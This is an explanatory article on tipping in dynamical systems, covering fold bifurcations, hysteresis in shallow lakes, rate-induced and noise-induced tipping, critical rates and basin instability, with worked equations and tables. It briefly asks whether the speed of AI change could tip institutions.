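# Rate-Induced and Noise-Induced Tipping, and Whether the Speed of AI Change Is a Tipping Risk

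## Stable states, basins and thresholds

Tipping is a change that begins when something pushes a system past a limit and then continues under the system's own dynamics. The change can be out of proportion to its cause. A shallow lake can turn from clear to murky within a few years although the phosphorus reaching it has risen only gradually, and an ocean current may shut down, or a power grid black out, in a similar way. The theory of tipping comes from the mathematics of dynamical systems. In the best-studied mechanism, conditions gradually reach a level at which the old state ceases to exist. Two other mechanisms can cause tipping without conditions reaching such a level. In rate-induced tipping, conditions change too fast for the system to keep up. In noise-induced tipping, random disturbances push the system out of the range from which it recovers. Both are described using terms from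 the best-studied mechanism, so this section explains that one first.

### A system and its driver

Let x stand for the *state* of a system, meaning the quantity or quantities that describe it at a given moment: the murkiness of a lake, the size of a population, an employment rate. Let λ(t) stand for the *driver*, an outside condition that changes over time and acts on the system, such as the flow of phosphorus into the lake. Then

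dx/dt = f(x, λ(t)).

The left side is how fast the state is changing, and f is the rule that determines this speed from the present state and driver. *Tipping points in open systems* (Ashwin, Wieczorek and colleagues, 2011) starts from this equation and calls a system "open" if it has inputs that can change its course, which covers every real system.

The equation is hard to analyse because x and λ change at the same time. The usual approach is to freeze the driver, holding λ constant, and find where x settles. Repeating this for every value of λ gives a map of where the system would end up if conditions stayed as they are. Equilibria, basins and thresholds are all features of this frozen map. Conditions in the real system are never frozen, and much of the theory of tipping concerns when the map still predicts the system's behaviour well.

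### A ball in a landscape of hollows

The system can be thought of as a ball on hilly ground. The ball's position is the state of the system, and the shape of the ground depends on the driver. The bottom of a hollow is a *stable equilibrium*, a state the system returns to after a small disturbance while the driver stays fixed. The *basin of attraction* is the set of all states from which the ball rolls back to that bottom, which is the whole hollow out to the surrounding crests. The crest is the *basin boundary*. A ball balanced exactly on the crest would stay there, so the crest is also an equilibrium, but it is unstable because a ball nudged past it rolls somewhere else.

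Hollows differ in width and steepness. Steepness near the bottom determines the *relaxation time*, the time the system takes to undo most of a small disturbance. Width determines how large a push the system can survive. Scheffer, Carpenter and colleagues (2001), in *Catastrophic shifts in ecosystems*, call this width "resilience" and stress that a changing driver can shrink the hollow while the ball at the bottom barely moves. Someone who watches only the state may therefore notice little before the shift.

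The landscape is exact for a system with one variable and no noise, but it is easy to misread. Dechert, Gurevich and Heusler (2024), in *Potential Pitfalls in Visual Models of Tipping Points*, warn that readers tend to take the curve for a real hillside, when it is only a graph of a function V chosen so that dx/dt = −dV/dx. The slope sets the ball's velocity, not its acceleration as on a real hill, so the ball has no momentum and cannot roll through the bottom and up the other side. When there are random disturbances, the ball's single position has to be replaced by the probability of finding the system in each position. For systems of many interacting variables, such as most ecosystems, a suitable V usually does not exist, as Hastings, Petrovskii and colleagues (2026) note in *Tipping points in complex ecological systems*, so researchers construct a substitute called the quasi-potential.

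### When the hollow disappears

The simplest equation that shows the familiar kind of tipping is

dx/dt = x² − μ,

where μ plays the part of the driver. Freeze μ at 1. The right side is zero at x = −1 and at x = +1, so these are the equilibria. At x = −2 the speed is +3 and the state rises towards −1. At x = 0 the speed is −1 and the state falls towards −1. At x = 2 it is +3 again, and the state runs away upwards. So −1 is stable, +1 is the basin boundary, and the basin is everything below +1. For any positive μ the same reasoning puts the stable state at −√μ and the unstable one at +√μ.

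To find the relaxation time, displace the state slightly, to x = −√μ + y. Substituting gives dy/dt = −2√μ·y + y², and for small y the squared term hardly matters. The disturbance then shrinks in proportion to e^(−2√μ·t), and after a time 1/(2√μ) about 37 percent of it is left. Lowering μ has these effects:

| μ | Stable state | Basin boundary | Distance between them | Relaxation time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
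| 1 | −1 | +1 | 2 | 0.5 |
| 0.25 | −0.5 | +0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.01 | −0.1 | +0.1 | 0.2 | 5 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | infinite |

As μ falls, the hollow gets narrower and flatter. At μ = 0 its bottom meets the crest, and for negative μ the right side of the equation is positive everywhere, so x rises without end. (A real system would settle in another hollow, which this simple equation leaves out.) Mathematicians call this merger a fold or saddle-node bifurcation. The value μ = 0 is a *static threshold*, a level of the driver at which a stable equilibrium disappears or loses stability. Tipping caused by crossing such a threshold and staying beyond it is *bifurcation-induced tipping*.

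The threshold is static because the transition occurs however slowly the driver passes the critical level. Wieczorek, Xie and Ashwin (2021) define the mechanism by this feature in *Rate-Induced Tipping*. Their examples of critical levels include the freshwater inflow at which the Atlantic's overturning circulation collapses and the power consumption at which a grid fails.

Crossing the critical level does not always cause tipping. When μ = −0.01, the system takes π/√0.01, or about 31 units of time, to move from far below zero to far above it, and it spends most of that time near x = 0, where the stable state used to be. If μ rises back above zero soon enough, the stable state reappears while the system is still in its basin. Ritchie, Alkhayuon and colleagues (2023) report in *Rate-induced tipping in natural and human systems* that, in general, a driver can exceed a critical level without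 causing tipping if the excursion is short compared with the system's own timescale.

### Hysteresis

Suppose the driver does come back, but too late. What happens then depends on the second hollow, and for that a slightly richer equation is necessary. Scheffer and colleagues offer one:

dx/dt = a − bx + r·x^p/(x^p + h^p).

For a lake, x is the amount of nutrient suspended in algae, which makes the water turbid. The driver a is the inflow of nutrients, b is the rate at which the lake loses them, and the last term is recycling within the lake, which increases steeply as x passes a level near h. Two stable states can exist only if the steepest slope of the recycling term exceeds b. Otherwise, losses always grow faster than recycling as x increases, so there is only one stable state.

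With b = r = h = 1 and p = 8, the steepest slope is about 2. At an inflow of a = 0.5, the lake has a clear state near x = 0.50, a turbid state near 1.45, and a basin boundary at exactly 1. If the lake starts in the clear state and the inflow rises slowly, the water stays fairly clear until a reaches about 0.66, where x is still only 0.77. Then the clear state vanishes and x climbs to about 1.64. Cutting the inflow back to 0.65, or even to 0.5, does not restore clear water, because the lake remains in the turbid state, which vanishes only when a falls to about 0.39. This failure to return when the driver goes back to its former level is called *hysteresis*. Between 0.39 and 0.66, the condition of the lake depends on its history as well as the inflow.

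*Resilience of Alternative Stable States during the Recovery of Shallow Lakes*, by Ibelings, Portielje and colleagues, follows Lake Veluwe in the Netherlands through about three decades. The lake's underwater plants disappeared in the late 1960s at phosphorus concentrations above 0.20 milligrams per litre and returned only when concentrations were below 0.10. In 1979, managers cut the phosphorus load from more than 3 grams per square metre a year to about 1. Algae declined promptly, but the water stayed murky, mainly because bream, along with the wind, kept stirring up the bottom. Clear water returned to the whole lake around 1996, after commercial fishing had reduced bream from 120 to 40 kilograms per hectare.

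The gap between 0.20 and 0.10 matches the theory's prediction, but the evidence is not conclusive. Ibelings and colleagues reconstructed the plant cover of the early years partly from counts of plant-eating birds, and they concede that field data alone could not formally demonstrate cause and effect. The lake also spent about a decade with clear water over its plant beds and turbid water elsewhere, which no model with a single x can reproduce.

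### Three ways out of a basin

In everything so far the driver moved slowly and nothing shook the ball. Ashwin and colleagues dropped these assumptions one at a time and proposed three categories:

- *Bifurcation-induced tipping*: the system changes abruptly or qualitatively because its stable state goes through a bifurcation.
- *Noise-induced tipping*: random fluctuations carry the system away from a stable state that still exists.
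- *Rate-induced tipping*: the stable state moves as the driver changes, and the system fails to follow it.

The first category depends on a separation of timescales, a condition Ashwin and colleagues take from earlier work by Thompson and Sieber. The driver must drift much more slowly than the system's slowest recovery, and that recovery must be much slower than all the others. The first requirement keeps the ball near the bottom of its hollow, so that the frozen map describes the real system. The second allows a single variable to represent many. Ashwin and colleagues add that nothing guarantees the condition in a given system, and that the "drift rate" of a driver is hard to define in general. The condition eventually fails even in the example above, because the recovery rate, 2√μ, goes to zero at the threshold. However slowly μ declines, the state lags behind near the threshold.

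They used one small climate model to show that each mechanism can work alone. In the model, the average temperature of an ocean-covered planet depends on the sunlight it absorbs and the heat it radiates. Cooling adds ice, which reflects sunlight and causes more cooling. The model has a stable warm state and, at a lower temperature, an unstable state that marks the edge of the warm state's basin.

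One run dimmed the sun by 0.04 percent of its initial strength each year until the two states merged. Another kept every condition fixed and added random disturbances, which eventually pushed the temperature past the threshold. The rate-induced runs removed the noise and shifted the planet's reflectivity smoothly from one setting to another, with a stable warm state available throughout. The temperature returned to the warm state when the parameter that scales the speed of the shift was 0.18 per year, but ran away at 0.19, so the critical rate, the speed at which the outcome switches, lay near 0.185. The model is far too crude to forecast anything about the Earth, but it shows that a system can tip without a bifurcation or noise.

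The review *Tipping Points and Cascading Transitions* (2025) still uses this scheme. Hastings and colleagues add other kinds of tipping, including tipping by a single large shock and tipping at the end of a long transient, a period in which a system only seems to have settled. They also doubt that rate-induced and noise-induced tipping can be strictly separated, because a disturbance that persists for a long time in one direction looks much like a moving driver.

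Real events may well combine these mechanisms. *‘Tipping points’ confuse and can distract from urgent climate action* (Kopp, Gilmore and colleagues, 2025) points to global climate models in which the Atlantic circulation collapses in some runs but not others under identical greenhouse gas trajectories. If the ocean behaves this way, there is no single level of the driver at which the circulation collapses.

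### Fast, large and hard to reverse

The phrase "tipping point" is now used well beyond these definitions. Kopp and colleagues complain that it covers ocean currents, social cohesion, clean energy prices and food waste, and that even the climate examples do not share one set of properties. Ice sheet loss is self-amplifying and irreversible but not abrupt on human timescales. Summer Arctic sea ice loss, an early candidate, seems to be neither self-amplifying nor irreversible.

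Researchers who favour the term have partly answered this objection by specifying which property is essential. Global Tipping Points (2023), an international assessment, treats self-perpetuating change beyond a threshold as essential, and abruptness and irreversibility as common but optional. In the 2025 edition, *Positive tipping points* (Alkemade, Constantino and colleagues, 2025) describes self-propelling change to an alternative stable state and counts Norway's switch to electric cars as an example.

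A change can be fast, large or hard to reverse without the state leaving its basin. It can be fast because the driver is fast and the system keeps pace with it. It can be large because the equilibrium responds steeply to the driver. Scheffer and colleagues distinguish this steep response, which runs back along the same curve when conditions improve, from the folded response that produces hysteresis. They note that deep lakes may respond smoothly where shallow ones flip. A change can also be hard to reverse only because the system relaxes slowly, taking a century, for example, to return to equilibrium.

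One can test whether a system has tipped by imagining that the driver stops where it is. If the state then settles back to the equilibrium it had been following, the system has lagged but not tipped. If that equilibrium has gone, or the state now lies beyond the basin boundary, the system keeps moving away even though the driver has stopped. The test misses large excursions that end with a return to the original state, which can happen in systems with two or more variables. Wieczorek and colleagues count these as tipping too, so tipping does not strictly have to be permanent.

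AI is now a driver in this sense for the firms, schools and regulators that have to adjust to it, and it may speed up further. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, find that the feedback by which AI accelerates AI research appears to be strengthening. Do these institutions have a basin boundary that fast enough change, or a large enough shock, could push them across, or does faster change only make adjustment harder?

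## How a system loses a moving equilibrium

A system that adjusts at a limited speed always lags behind a moving equilibrium. While it stays close, it is *tracking* the equilibrium, and rate-induced tipping is the loss of tracking. A linear model gives the size of the lag, and the fold equation from the previous section, with its equilibrium now moving, gives an exact speed at which tracking fails.

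### The lag

Ashwin and colleagues begin with a system whose speed of recovery is proportional to its distance from equilibrium. With one variable, their model is

dx/dt = −k(x − e),

where e is the present position of the equilibrium and 1/k is the relaxation time. Suppose the driver moves e upwards at a constant speed v, and let z = e − x be the lag. The movement of the equilibrium adds v to the lag per unit of time, and recovery removes kz, so

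dz/dt = v − kz.

The lag grows until the two terms balance, at z = v/k. From then on the state moves as fast as the equilibrium and stays behind it by a distance equal to the drift speed times the relaxation time. If the equilibrium moves 3 units a year and the relaxation time is two months, the lag is half a unit.

A system that follows this equation cannot tip, because the pull towards equilibrium strengthens without limit as the state falls behind. Faster change only increases the lag. This is a *graded rate effect*, in which damage grows smoothly with the speed of change, with no critical rate. To represent tipping, Ashwin and colleagues add a *tipping radius* R, a distance from the equilibrium beyond which tracking counts as lost and the linear equation no longer applies. Under steady drift, the system tips if v/k exceeds R.

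When the drift speed varies, the lag depends on past speeds, especially recent ones. A one-variable system is safe if v never exceeds kR. A short burst above that speed won't necessarily tip the system, because the lag takes about a relaxation time to build up. In a system with several variables, the safe speed can be lower than the slowest recovery rate suggests, because some disturbances grow before they shrink.

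### A landscape that slides

In the linear model, R is an assumption. A nonlinear equation produces its own limit. Take dx/dt = x² − μ from the previous section and let the driver shift the whole landscape sideways at speed r:

dx/dt = (x + λ)² − μ, with dλ/dt = r.

If λ is held fixed at any value, the system has a stable state at −λ − √μ and a basin boundary at −λ + √μ. As λ increases, both move down and stay 2√μ apart. Ritchie and Sieber (2015), in *Early-warning indicators for rate-induced tipping*, compare this to a ball in a well that moves without changing shape. Because the stable state exists at every fixed value of λ, there is no static threshold.

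Now measure the state relative to the moving landscape, with y = x + λ. Since dy/dt = dx/dt + dλ/dt,

dy/dt = y² − μ + r.

This is the original fold equation with μ − r in place of μ, so the earlier results carry over. For r below μ, the stable rest point, y = −√(μ − r), is a state that follows its equilibrium at a constant lag of √μ − √(μ − r). A state that passes the unstable rest point, y = +√(μ − r), cannot return while the drift continues. The two points merge at r = μ, which is therefore the critical rate under unending drift. At higher speeds no state can keep up, even though a stable state exists at every fixed λ.

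With μ = 1 and a relaxation time of 0.5, the numbers are:

| Drift speed r | Actual lag | Linear estimate, r/2 | Distance from the state to the point of no return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 1.90 |
| 0.5 | 0.29 | 0.25 | 1.41 |
| 0.9 | 0.68 | 0.45 | 0.63 |
| 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.495 | 0.20 |
| 1.1 | none: tracking fails | 0.55 | none |

Tracking fails at r = 1.1 because the pull towards equilibrium never exceeds 1. Its strength is 1 − y², which is zero at the equilibrium, rises to 1 halfway to the basin boundary, and falls back to zero at the boundary. The state falls behind the moving equilibrium until the pull equals the drift speed, which cannot happen at r = 1.1. Likewise, in any one-variable system whose landscape slides without changing shape, the highest drift speed the state can follow forever equals the strongest pull between the equilibrium and the boundary.

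The width of the basin is therefore a poor guide to how fast a change the system can follow. Using the true distance to the boundary, 2, as the tipping radius in the linear model gives a critical rate of 4, which is four times too high. Ashwin and colleagues get the right rate with an "effective" radius of √μ/2, here 0.5, but they found this value by working backwards from the nonlinear solution. They warn that in general the effective radius depends on the shape of the basin and the path of the driver.

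The highest speed a system can survive also depends on its starting state. If an earlier disturbance has left the system at y = 0.5 when the drift begins, it can survive only speeds up to 1 − 0.5², or 0.75. *Rate-induced tipping in complex high-dimensional ecological networks* (2023) criticises earlier work for deriving critical rates from one particular starting state.

The change of coordinates also shows that the distinction between rate-induced and bifurcation-induced tipping depends partly on which quantity is treated as the driver. The example has no static threshold in λ, but it has an ordinary one, a fold, in the speed r at r = μ. The translation is this simple only because the drift is steady, and when the speed varies, the problem generally does not reduce to a bifurcation.

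### When the driver stops

No real driver moves forever. Suppose λ starts from rest, increases at a constant speed r above 1, and then stops. The state starts at y = −1. While the driver moves,

dy/dt = y² + (r − 1).

Once it stops, the basin boundary is at y = +1, so the outcome depends on whether y has reached +1 by then. The time needed to get from −1 to +1 is the integral of dy/(y² + r − 1), which equals (2/√(r − 1))·arctan(1/√(r − 1)). Multiplying by the speed gives the total shift that brings the system exactly to the boundary:

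shift = (2r/√(r − 1))·arctan(1/√(r − 1)).

| Speed of the driver | Total shift at which the system tips | How long the driver moves |
|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 29.7 | 29.4 |
| 1.1 | 8.8 | 8.0 |
| 1.5 | 4.1 | 2.7 |
| 2 | 3.1 | 1.6 |
| 5 | 2.3 | 0.5 |
| instant jump | 2 | 0 |

Speed and size trade off against each other, within limits. At speeds of 1 or less, no shift is large enough to tip the system. Below a shift of 2, no speed is high enough, because the old equilibrium still lies inside the basin of the new one. (When it lies outside, the system has *basin instability*.)

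Between these limits, a driver can move faster than the system could follow forever, and the system can still recover. At r = 1.1, a shift of 5 leaves the state at y = 0.06, slightly more than halfway to the boundary, and it then returns to equilibrium. If the shift continued at this speed, the state would take 8.0 units of time to reach the boundary and spend 6.4 of them between y = −0.5 and y = +0.5, where drift and pull almost cancel. For most of that time, the lag would look large but nearly stable.

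Zhang (2023), in *An Application of Optimal Control Theory to R-Tipping*, proved that, of all paths with the same total shift, the constant-speed ramp tips the system at the lowest top speed. The proof treats the driver's speed as a push added to the system's own motion and minimizes the total push needed to carry the state to the boundary. The best strategy is to push as hard as allowed the whole way, because any delay gives the system's pull toward equilibrium more time to undo the progress.

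In the example, a shift of 3 cannot tip the system unless the driver's speed reaches about 2.16 at some moment, so this is a safe speed limit for every path of that size. Reaching the limit does not guarantee tipping. For a driver that moves back and forth, Zhang's theorem uses the total distance travelled instead of the net shift, and the speed limit falls as that distance grows. If nobody knows how far the driver will eventually go, the only limit that is safe in every case is the one for unending drift, which is 1 here.

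A smoother path needs a higher top speed to cause tipping. Ritchie and Sieber let λ rise from 0 to 3 along an S-shaped curve, with dλ/dt = ελ(3 − λ), where ε sets how steep the curve is. The critical value, which they credit to Perryman and Wieczorek, is ε = 4/3. If the state follows the straight line x = −1 − λ/3, then dx/dt is −(ε/3)·λ(3 − λ), and the right side of the original equation, (x + λ)² − 1, is −(4/9)·λ(3 − λ). The two are equal when ε = 4/3. At the end of this path λ is 3 and x is −2, which is on the basin boundary. With a slightly smaller ε the state would settle at the new equilibrium, −4, and with a slightly larger one it would grow without bound.

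The driver's speed on this critical path peaks at 3, compared with 2.16 for the constant-speed ramp, because the S-curve stays near its top speed only briefly. Ritchie and Sieber note that when ε is just above the critical value, the escape becomes visible only as λ approaches 3 and the driver slows to a stop.

### A critical rate belongs to a path

The critical speed thus depends on the path, even for the same system and the same total shift. Ritchie and colleagues deal with this by writing the driver as λ(rt), where the function λ(u) fixes the shape and size of the change and the *rate parameter* r sets how quickly it unfolds. Doubling r runs the same history in half the time. The *critical rate* is the value of r at which the outcome switches between tracking and tipping for a fixed λ(u).

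The rate parameter r and the driver's speed dλ/dt are different quantities. The rate parameter has units of one over time, whereas the speed has units of the driver per unit of time and may change from moment to moment. The two are numerically equal for the straight path λ = rt, but for the S-curve, the critical rate parameter is 4/3 and the peak speed at that value is 3. A claim that a system tips above some critical rate is therefore incomplete without the driver's path.

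Even for a given path, the critical rate may not be unique. Beekmann and Lux-Gottschalk (2026), in *Optimal Control of Nonautonomous Saddle Node Bifurcations*, proved that it is unique for one important class, the fold equation with a temporary disturbance that can push it past its static threshold. They change coordinates in the opposite direction from the one above, turning an equilibrium that vanishes into one that always exists but moves. In this class, the system tips when the disturbance unfolds too *slowly*, because a slower disturbance keeps it beyond the threshold for longer.

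Other systems tip only at intermediate speeds. *Parameter shifts for nonautonomous systems in low dimension* (2015) contains an equation whose stable state starts near x = 0.2, rises to 2 when the driver is halfway through its change, and returns to 0.2. During the change, a second stable state appears below the first, with a basin boundary between them. If the driver changes slowly, the system follows the first stable state up and back. At intermediate speeds, the system falls too far behind, ends up below the boundary, and moves to the second stable state. At very high speeds, the system has hardly moved by the time the driver stops, so it is still close to the first stable state, which has returned to 0.2.

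A system can also switch between tracking and tipping at more than two rates. *Fractals in rate-induced tipping* (2026) calls a rate critical if every interval around it, however small, contains both rates at which the system tracks and rates at which it tips. The simplest examples have one critical rate, but systems with a fractal set on the basin boundary can have many. If the original state is an oscillation or chaotic motion instead of a fixed equilibrium, the outcome can also depend on where in its motion the system was when the driver changed. Hastings and colleagues describe this as a distribution of critical values instead of a single threshold.

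### Slow drivers that are too fast

One might expect a system to be safe if its driver changes much more slowly than the system recovers. Wieczorek and colleagues point out that this is wrong, because what has to be slow is the movement of the equilibrium. Its speed is

de/dt = (de/dλ)·(dλ/dt),

the sensitivity of the equilibrium to the driver times the speed of the driver. Replace λ by 20λ in the sliding example, so that each unit of the driver moves the equilibrium by 20 units. With μ = 1 the critical drift of the landscape is still 1, but the driver now reaches it at a speed of only 0.05. The recovery rate near equilibrium is 2, which is forty times larger. Ashwin and colleagues suggest comparing the relaxation time with the time the equilibrium takes to travel one tipping radius. Both are times, whereas the driver's speed and the recovery rate usually have different units and cannot be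 compared directly.

A small tipping radius has the same effect as high sensitivity. Hennessy, Popović and Sattar (2026), in *A minimal model for rate-induced tipping to extinction*, study fast-growing prey and slower-growing predators in a habitat that shrinks at a steady rate. The model includes an *Allee effect*, where a prey population below a certain size declines towards zero. As the habitat shrinks, it can support fewer predators. Predator numbers fall to match if the habitat shrinks slowly, but if it shrinks faster, too many predators remain and drive the prey below the Allee threshold, and both species die out.

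Hennessy and colleagues derive an approximate critical rate of

(1 − a)(2 − a)·δ/2,

where a is the Allee threshold as a fraction of the prey's equilibrium level and δ is the distance between the driver's starting value and the level at which coexistence becomes unstable. With a = 0.5 and δ = 0.05 the critical rate is about 0.019 per average predator lifetime. At that speed the habitat's capacity shrinks by less than 3 percent in a predator's lifetime. The critical rate is low because the system starts close to the edge, and it falls in proportion as δ gets smaller.

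The Allee effect makes the collapse permanent. In an earlier model by Vanselow, Wieczorek and Feudel, populations fell to almost nothing and then recovered, because extinction was never a stable state. Hennessy and colleagues regard that recovery as an artefact of the model.

### Disagreement over the definition

Researchers largely agree on which examples are rate-induced tipping, but have struggled to find a definition that covers them. In early work, a system had tipped if it left a chosen radius around the moving equilibrium, so the critical rate depended on the radius. The later standard is *end-point tracking*, in which the system tracks the equilibrium if its state converges to the equilibrium's final position, and tips otherwise.

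Hoyer-Leitzel and Nadeau (2021), in *Rethinking the Definition of Rate-Induced Tipping*, object that this fails when the driver never settles. In the sliding example at r = 0.5, the lag stays at 0.29 forever and the state never converges to the equilibrium. Read literally, the standard says that the system tips at every speed above zero, although its behaviour changes abruptly only at r = 1. They give a clearer case in

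dx/dt = −(x − e^(rt)),

where the equilibrium grows exponentially. Every solution approaches e^(rt)/(1 + r). At r = 0.5 the state ends up at two thirds of the equilibrium's value, and the gap between them grows without limit. Yet there is no boundary to cross, and every starting state leads to the same path. This is a graded rate effect of unlimited size.

Hoyer-Leitzel and Nadeau would therefore drop the equilibrium from the definition. Under their definition, a system tips when the path it has been following stops attracting nearby states. They cite a proof by Kuehn and Longo that, under some technical assumptions, this agrees with the standard definition for one-variable systems whose driver levels off in both the distant past and the distant future. Whether the two definitions agree for systems with several variables is an open question.

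Wieczorek and colleagues instead restrict their definition to drivers that eventually settle to a constant. They define a critical rate as an isolated value of r at which the state ends up on something that is not an attractor, such as the crest between two basins. This precise definition has allowed them to prove general theorems, but it does not apply to a driver that keeps growing. *Evaluating the skill of a geometric early warning for tipping* (2026) uses "rate-induced tipping" more broadly, for any case where changing a parameter of the driver's path alters the final state, even if that parameter is not a rate. On that usage, keeping the driver's speed at 2 and extending its total shift from 3.1 to 3.2 would also produce rate-induced tipping.

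The choice of definition matters most for drivers with no foreseeable end. For these drivers, a large and growing lag does not show tipping without evidence that states which used to return to the moving equilibrium no longer do.

### A population model with an exact solution

Most equations with a changing driver have no solution that one can write down. Yoshioka (2026), in *Rate-induced tipping in a solvable model with the Allee effect*, found one that does. Writing X for the size of a population and g for its growth rate, the model is

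dX/dt = gX·ln(K/X)·ln(X/a).

If the Allee threshold a is constant, a population that starts above it grows towards K, and one that starts below it dies out. The driver in this model is the threshold, which may follow any continuous path a(t) between 0 and K.

The substitution W = 1/ln(K/X) turns the equation into

dW/dt = g·[ln(K/a)·W − 1],

which is linear in W and therefore solvable even while a changes. Extinction corresponds to W reaching zero, which can happen at a definite time. It does happen if

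g·∫₀^∞ exp(−g·∫₀^s ln(K/a(u)) du) ds > 1/ln(K/X₀).

The left side depends only on the growth rate and the threshold's history relative to K, and the right side depends only on the starting population relative to K. The outcome therefore depends on the threshold's accumulated effect over time, not its value at any one moment.

In one of Yoshioka's calculations, K and g are both 1, and the threshold rises from 0.1 to 0.9 in a burst centred on t = 1. A population that starts at 0.40, four times the initial threshold, dies out at about t = 9.1, long after the threshold has stopped rising. The published extinction times imply a value of about 1.6 for the left side of the condition, so any population that starts below about 0.54 dies out. A slower rise would give the population more time to grow towards K before the threshold caught up with it.

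Unlike in the sliding landscape, the driver in this model moves the basin boundary but leaves the stable state at K, and a population that starts exactly at K never tips. Only populations still growing towards K are at risk. Wieczorek and colleagues' definition allows tipping from any starting state, so this can still count as rate-induced tipping, but the system does not lose a moving equilibrium.

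Yoshioka also fitted the model to membership of Japan's inland fisheries cooperatives, which rose from about 215,000 in 1963 to 567,000 in 1983 and fell back to 213,000 by 2023. The fitted curve stays within 8 percent of the data and reaches zero in 2051. The fit is weak evidence of rate-induced tipping because it adjusts seven quantities to twelve data points, and its lower limit for the threshold is about 10⁻⁷⁵ members, which has no practical meaning. Yoshioka mentions ageing members and environmental decline as likely causes, and either could produce a similar rise and fall without a critical rate.

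## When speed alone can tip a system

In the sliding landscape, no speed could tip the system unless the total shift exceeded 2, the distance from the stable state to the basin boundary. A similar test works for many other systems without simulating a moving driver. It compares the position of the stable equilibrium when the driver is fixed at its old value with the basin of the same equilibrium when the driver is fixed at its new value. If the old position lies outside the new basin, the system has *basin instability* for that change, and speed alone can tip it.

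O'Keeffe and Wieczorek (2019), in *Tipping phenomena and points of no return in ecosystems*, define basin instability for a whole path of the driver. An equilibrium e is basin unstable on a path if the driver visits some value p₁ and later a value p₂ such that e(p₁) is neither in the basin of e(p₂) nor on its edge. Because the order matters, the same range of values can be dangerous to cross in one direction and harmless in the other.

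### What a yes guarantees

Suppose the driver moves slowly to p₁. *Parameter shifts for nonautonomous systems in low dimension* proves that a system tracks its equilibrium under any slow enough change, as long as the equilibrium stays stable along the way. The state is then very close to e(p₁). Now the driver jumps to p₂ so quickly that the state hardly moves. This leaves the state outside the basin of e(p₂), so it ends up somewhere else. A slow move from p₁ to p₂ would have kept the system on track, so at least one critical rate lies between the slow and fast speeds.

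Kiers and Jones (2018), in *On Conditions for Rate-induced Tipping in Multi-Dimensional Dynamical Systems*, proved a version of this for any number of variables. If the starting equilibrium lies in the basin of a different equilibrium under the final conditions, moving along the whole path fast enough causes tipping. If the dangerous pair of values, p₁ and p₂, lies partway along the path, speeding everything up by the same factor may not cause tipping, so their proof has the driver change slowly until p₁, quickly from p₁ to p₂, and slowly again after that.

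Basin instability therefore guarantees that some timing of the driver tips the system, but the actual timing may be different. O'Keeffe and Wieczorek give an example in which the driver moves into the region of basin instability and back out, and the system does not tip at any speed unless the driver also crosses a static threshold.

The main example is a model of plants and herbivores in which the plants' growth rate increases. The new equilibrium has more herbivores and about the same amount of plant matter, so the change should benefit the herbivores. But herbivores take time to multiply. If plant growth speeds up too quickly, the plants pass the density at which herbivores graze best. More vegetation then means less grazing, and the herbivores die out even though food is plentiful. Starting from a plant growth rate of 0.75 per day, the equilibrium becomes basin unstable when the rate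 passes about 1.08, although there is no static threshold on the path. For a one-way rise past that value, the herbivores collapse if the growth rate ever increases faster than about 0.045 per day per day.

### How far to trust a no

A system with one continuously changing variable that starts at equilibrium cannot undergo rate-induced tipping if the equilibrium's basin of attraction always contains every position the equilibrium has held so far. The state always moves straight towards the equilibrium's current position, so it stays within the range the equilibrium has already covered and cannot reach the basin's boundary. *Parameter shifts for nonautonomous systems in low dimension* proves this. *The role of coupling and timescales for interacting tipping elements* (2025) uses the result to argue that one of its model systems probably cannot tip from speed alone, though the system might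 still overshoot a static threshold safely.

The theorem fails with two variables. In a counterexample by Kiers and Jones, a loop around each stable equilibrium forms the edge of its basin. Every earlier position of the equilibrium lies inside its later basins, yet the system can tip. A state that spirals towards its equilibrium can pass through places where the equilibrium has never been, and the moving boundary can cross it there, leaving it outside the basin.

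Kiers and Jones propose a stricter condition, forward inflowing stability, which rules out rate-induced tipping in any number of dimensions but is hard to verify. It is easy to check in *monotone* systems, where a state that starts higher than another in a suitable ordering stays higher. In these systems, comparing the positions of the equilibria over time is enough.

A system that changes in steps can pass the basin test and still tip. *Rate-induced Tipping in Discrete-time Dynamical Systems* (2019) gives an example with a single variable. A state that moves in jumps can land on the far side of a boundary without passing through the points in between.

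In practice, the test works better than the theorems guarantee. Ritchie and colleagues found that basin instability seemed to be both necessary and sufficient for rate-induced tipping in all their examples, which included models of an ocean current and a power grid. If the test finds no basin instability in a system with many variables, that is therefore good evidence, but not proof, that the system is safe.

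### The tilted fold

Ritchie and colleagues illustrate the test with a modified fold equation:

dx/dt = −x·[(x − A − sλ)² + λ].

The state x = 0 is the collapsed state, and it is stable. For negative λ there are two more equilibria, at A + sλ ± √(−λ). The upper one is the stable state of interest, and the lower one is the boundary of its basin. They merge at λ = 0, the static threshold. The number s is the *tilt*, which sets how far a change in the driver carries both of them along. With A = 3.2 and s = 4, their positions are:

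| λ | Stable state | Basin boundary |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 1.91 | 0.49 |
| −0.21 | 2.82 | 1.91 |
| −0.1 | 3.12 | 2.48 |
| 0 | 3.20 | 3.20 |

Suppose the driver rises from −0.5 to −0.1 and stays there. It never reaches the static threshold, and the system has a stable state at every point on the way. But the old stable state, 1.91, is below the new boundary, 2.48, so the system is basin unstable.

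The driver follows a smooth curve that steepens and then levels off. With a rate parameter of r = 1, the state has climbed to about 2.86 by the time the driver stops. This is above the boundary, so the state continues to 3.12. At r = 3, the state has reached only about 2.28 when the driver stops, and it falls back to zero. Numerical solutions for other rates give a critical rate close to 2.

The table also shows that the speed of a lasting shift matters only if its size is between about 0.29 and 0.5. A smaller shift is safe at any speed because the boundary doesn't reach the old stable state until λ ≈ −0.21. A lasting shift of more than 0.5 crosses the static threshold and tips the system at any speed.

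Without the tilt, this range disappears, because the stable state and the boundary approach each other from opposite sides and merge before the boundary can reach the old stable state. For a driver that starts at −0.5, speed alone can tip the system only if the tilt exceeds about 1.4. The static threshold is at λ = 0 whatever the tilt, so an analysis of that threshold alone would not reveal this danger.

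### Drivers that turn back

In the cases so far, the driver moves to a new level and stays there. If it returns to its old level, there can be more than one critical rate.

Take a pulse in the tilted fold that peaks below the static threshold. A slow pulse is harmless because the system follows it out and back, and a very fast one is harmless because the state barely moves. For some peak heights, pulses of intermediate speed tip the system, so there are two critical rates. If the peak goes slightly past the static threshold, there can be three:

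| Speed of the pulse | Outcome | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Very slow | Tips | The driver spends too long past the static threshold |
| Slow | Recovers | The overshoot is short, and the system can still follow the driver |
| Faster | Tips | The system can no longer follow the driver |
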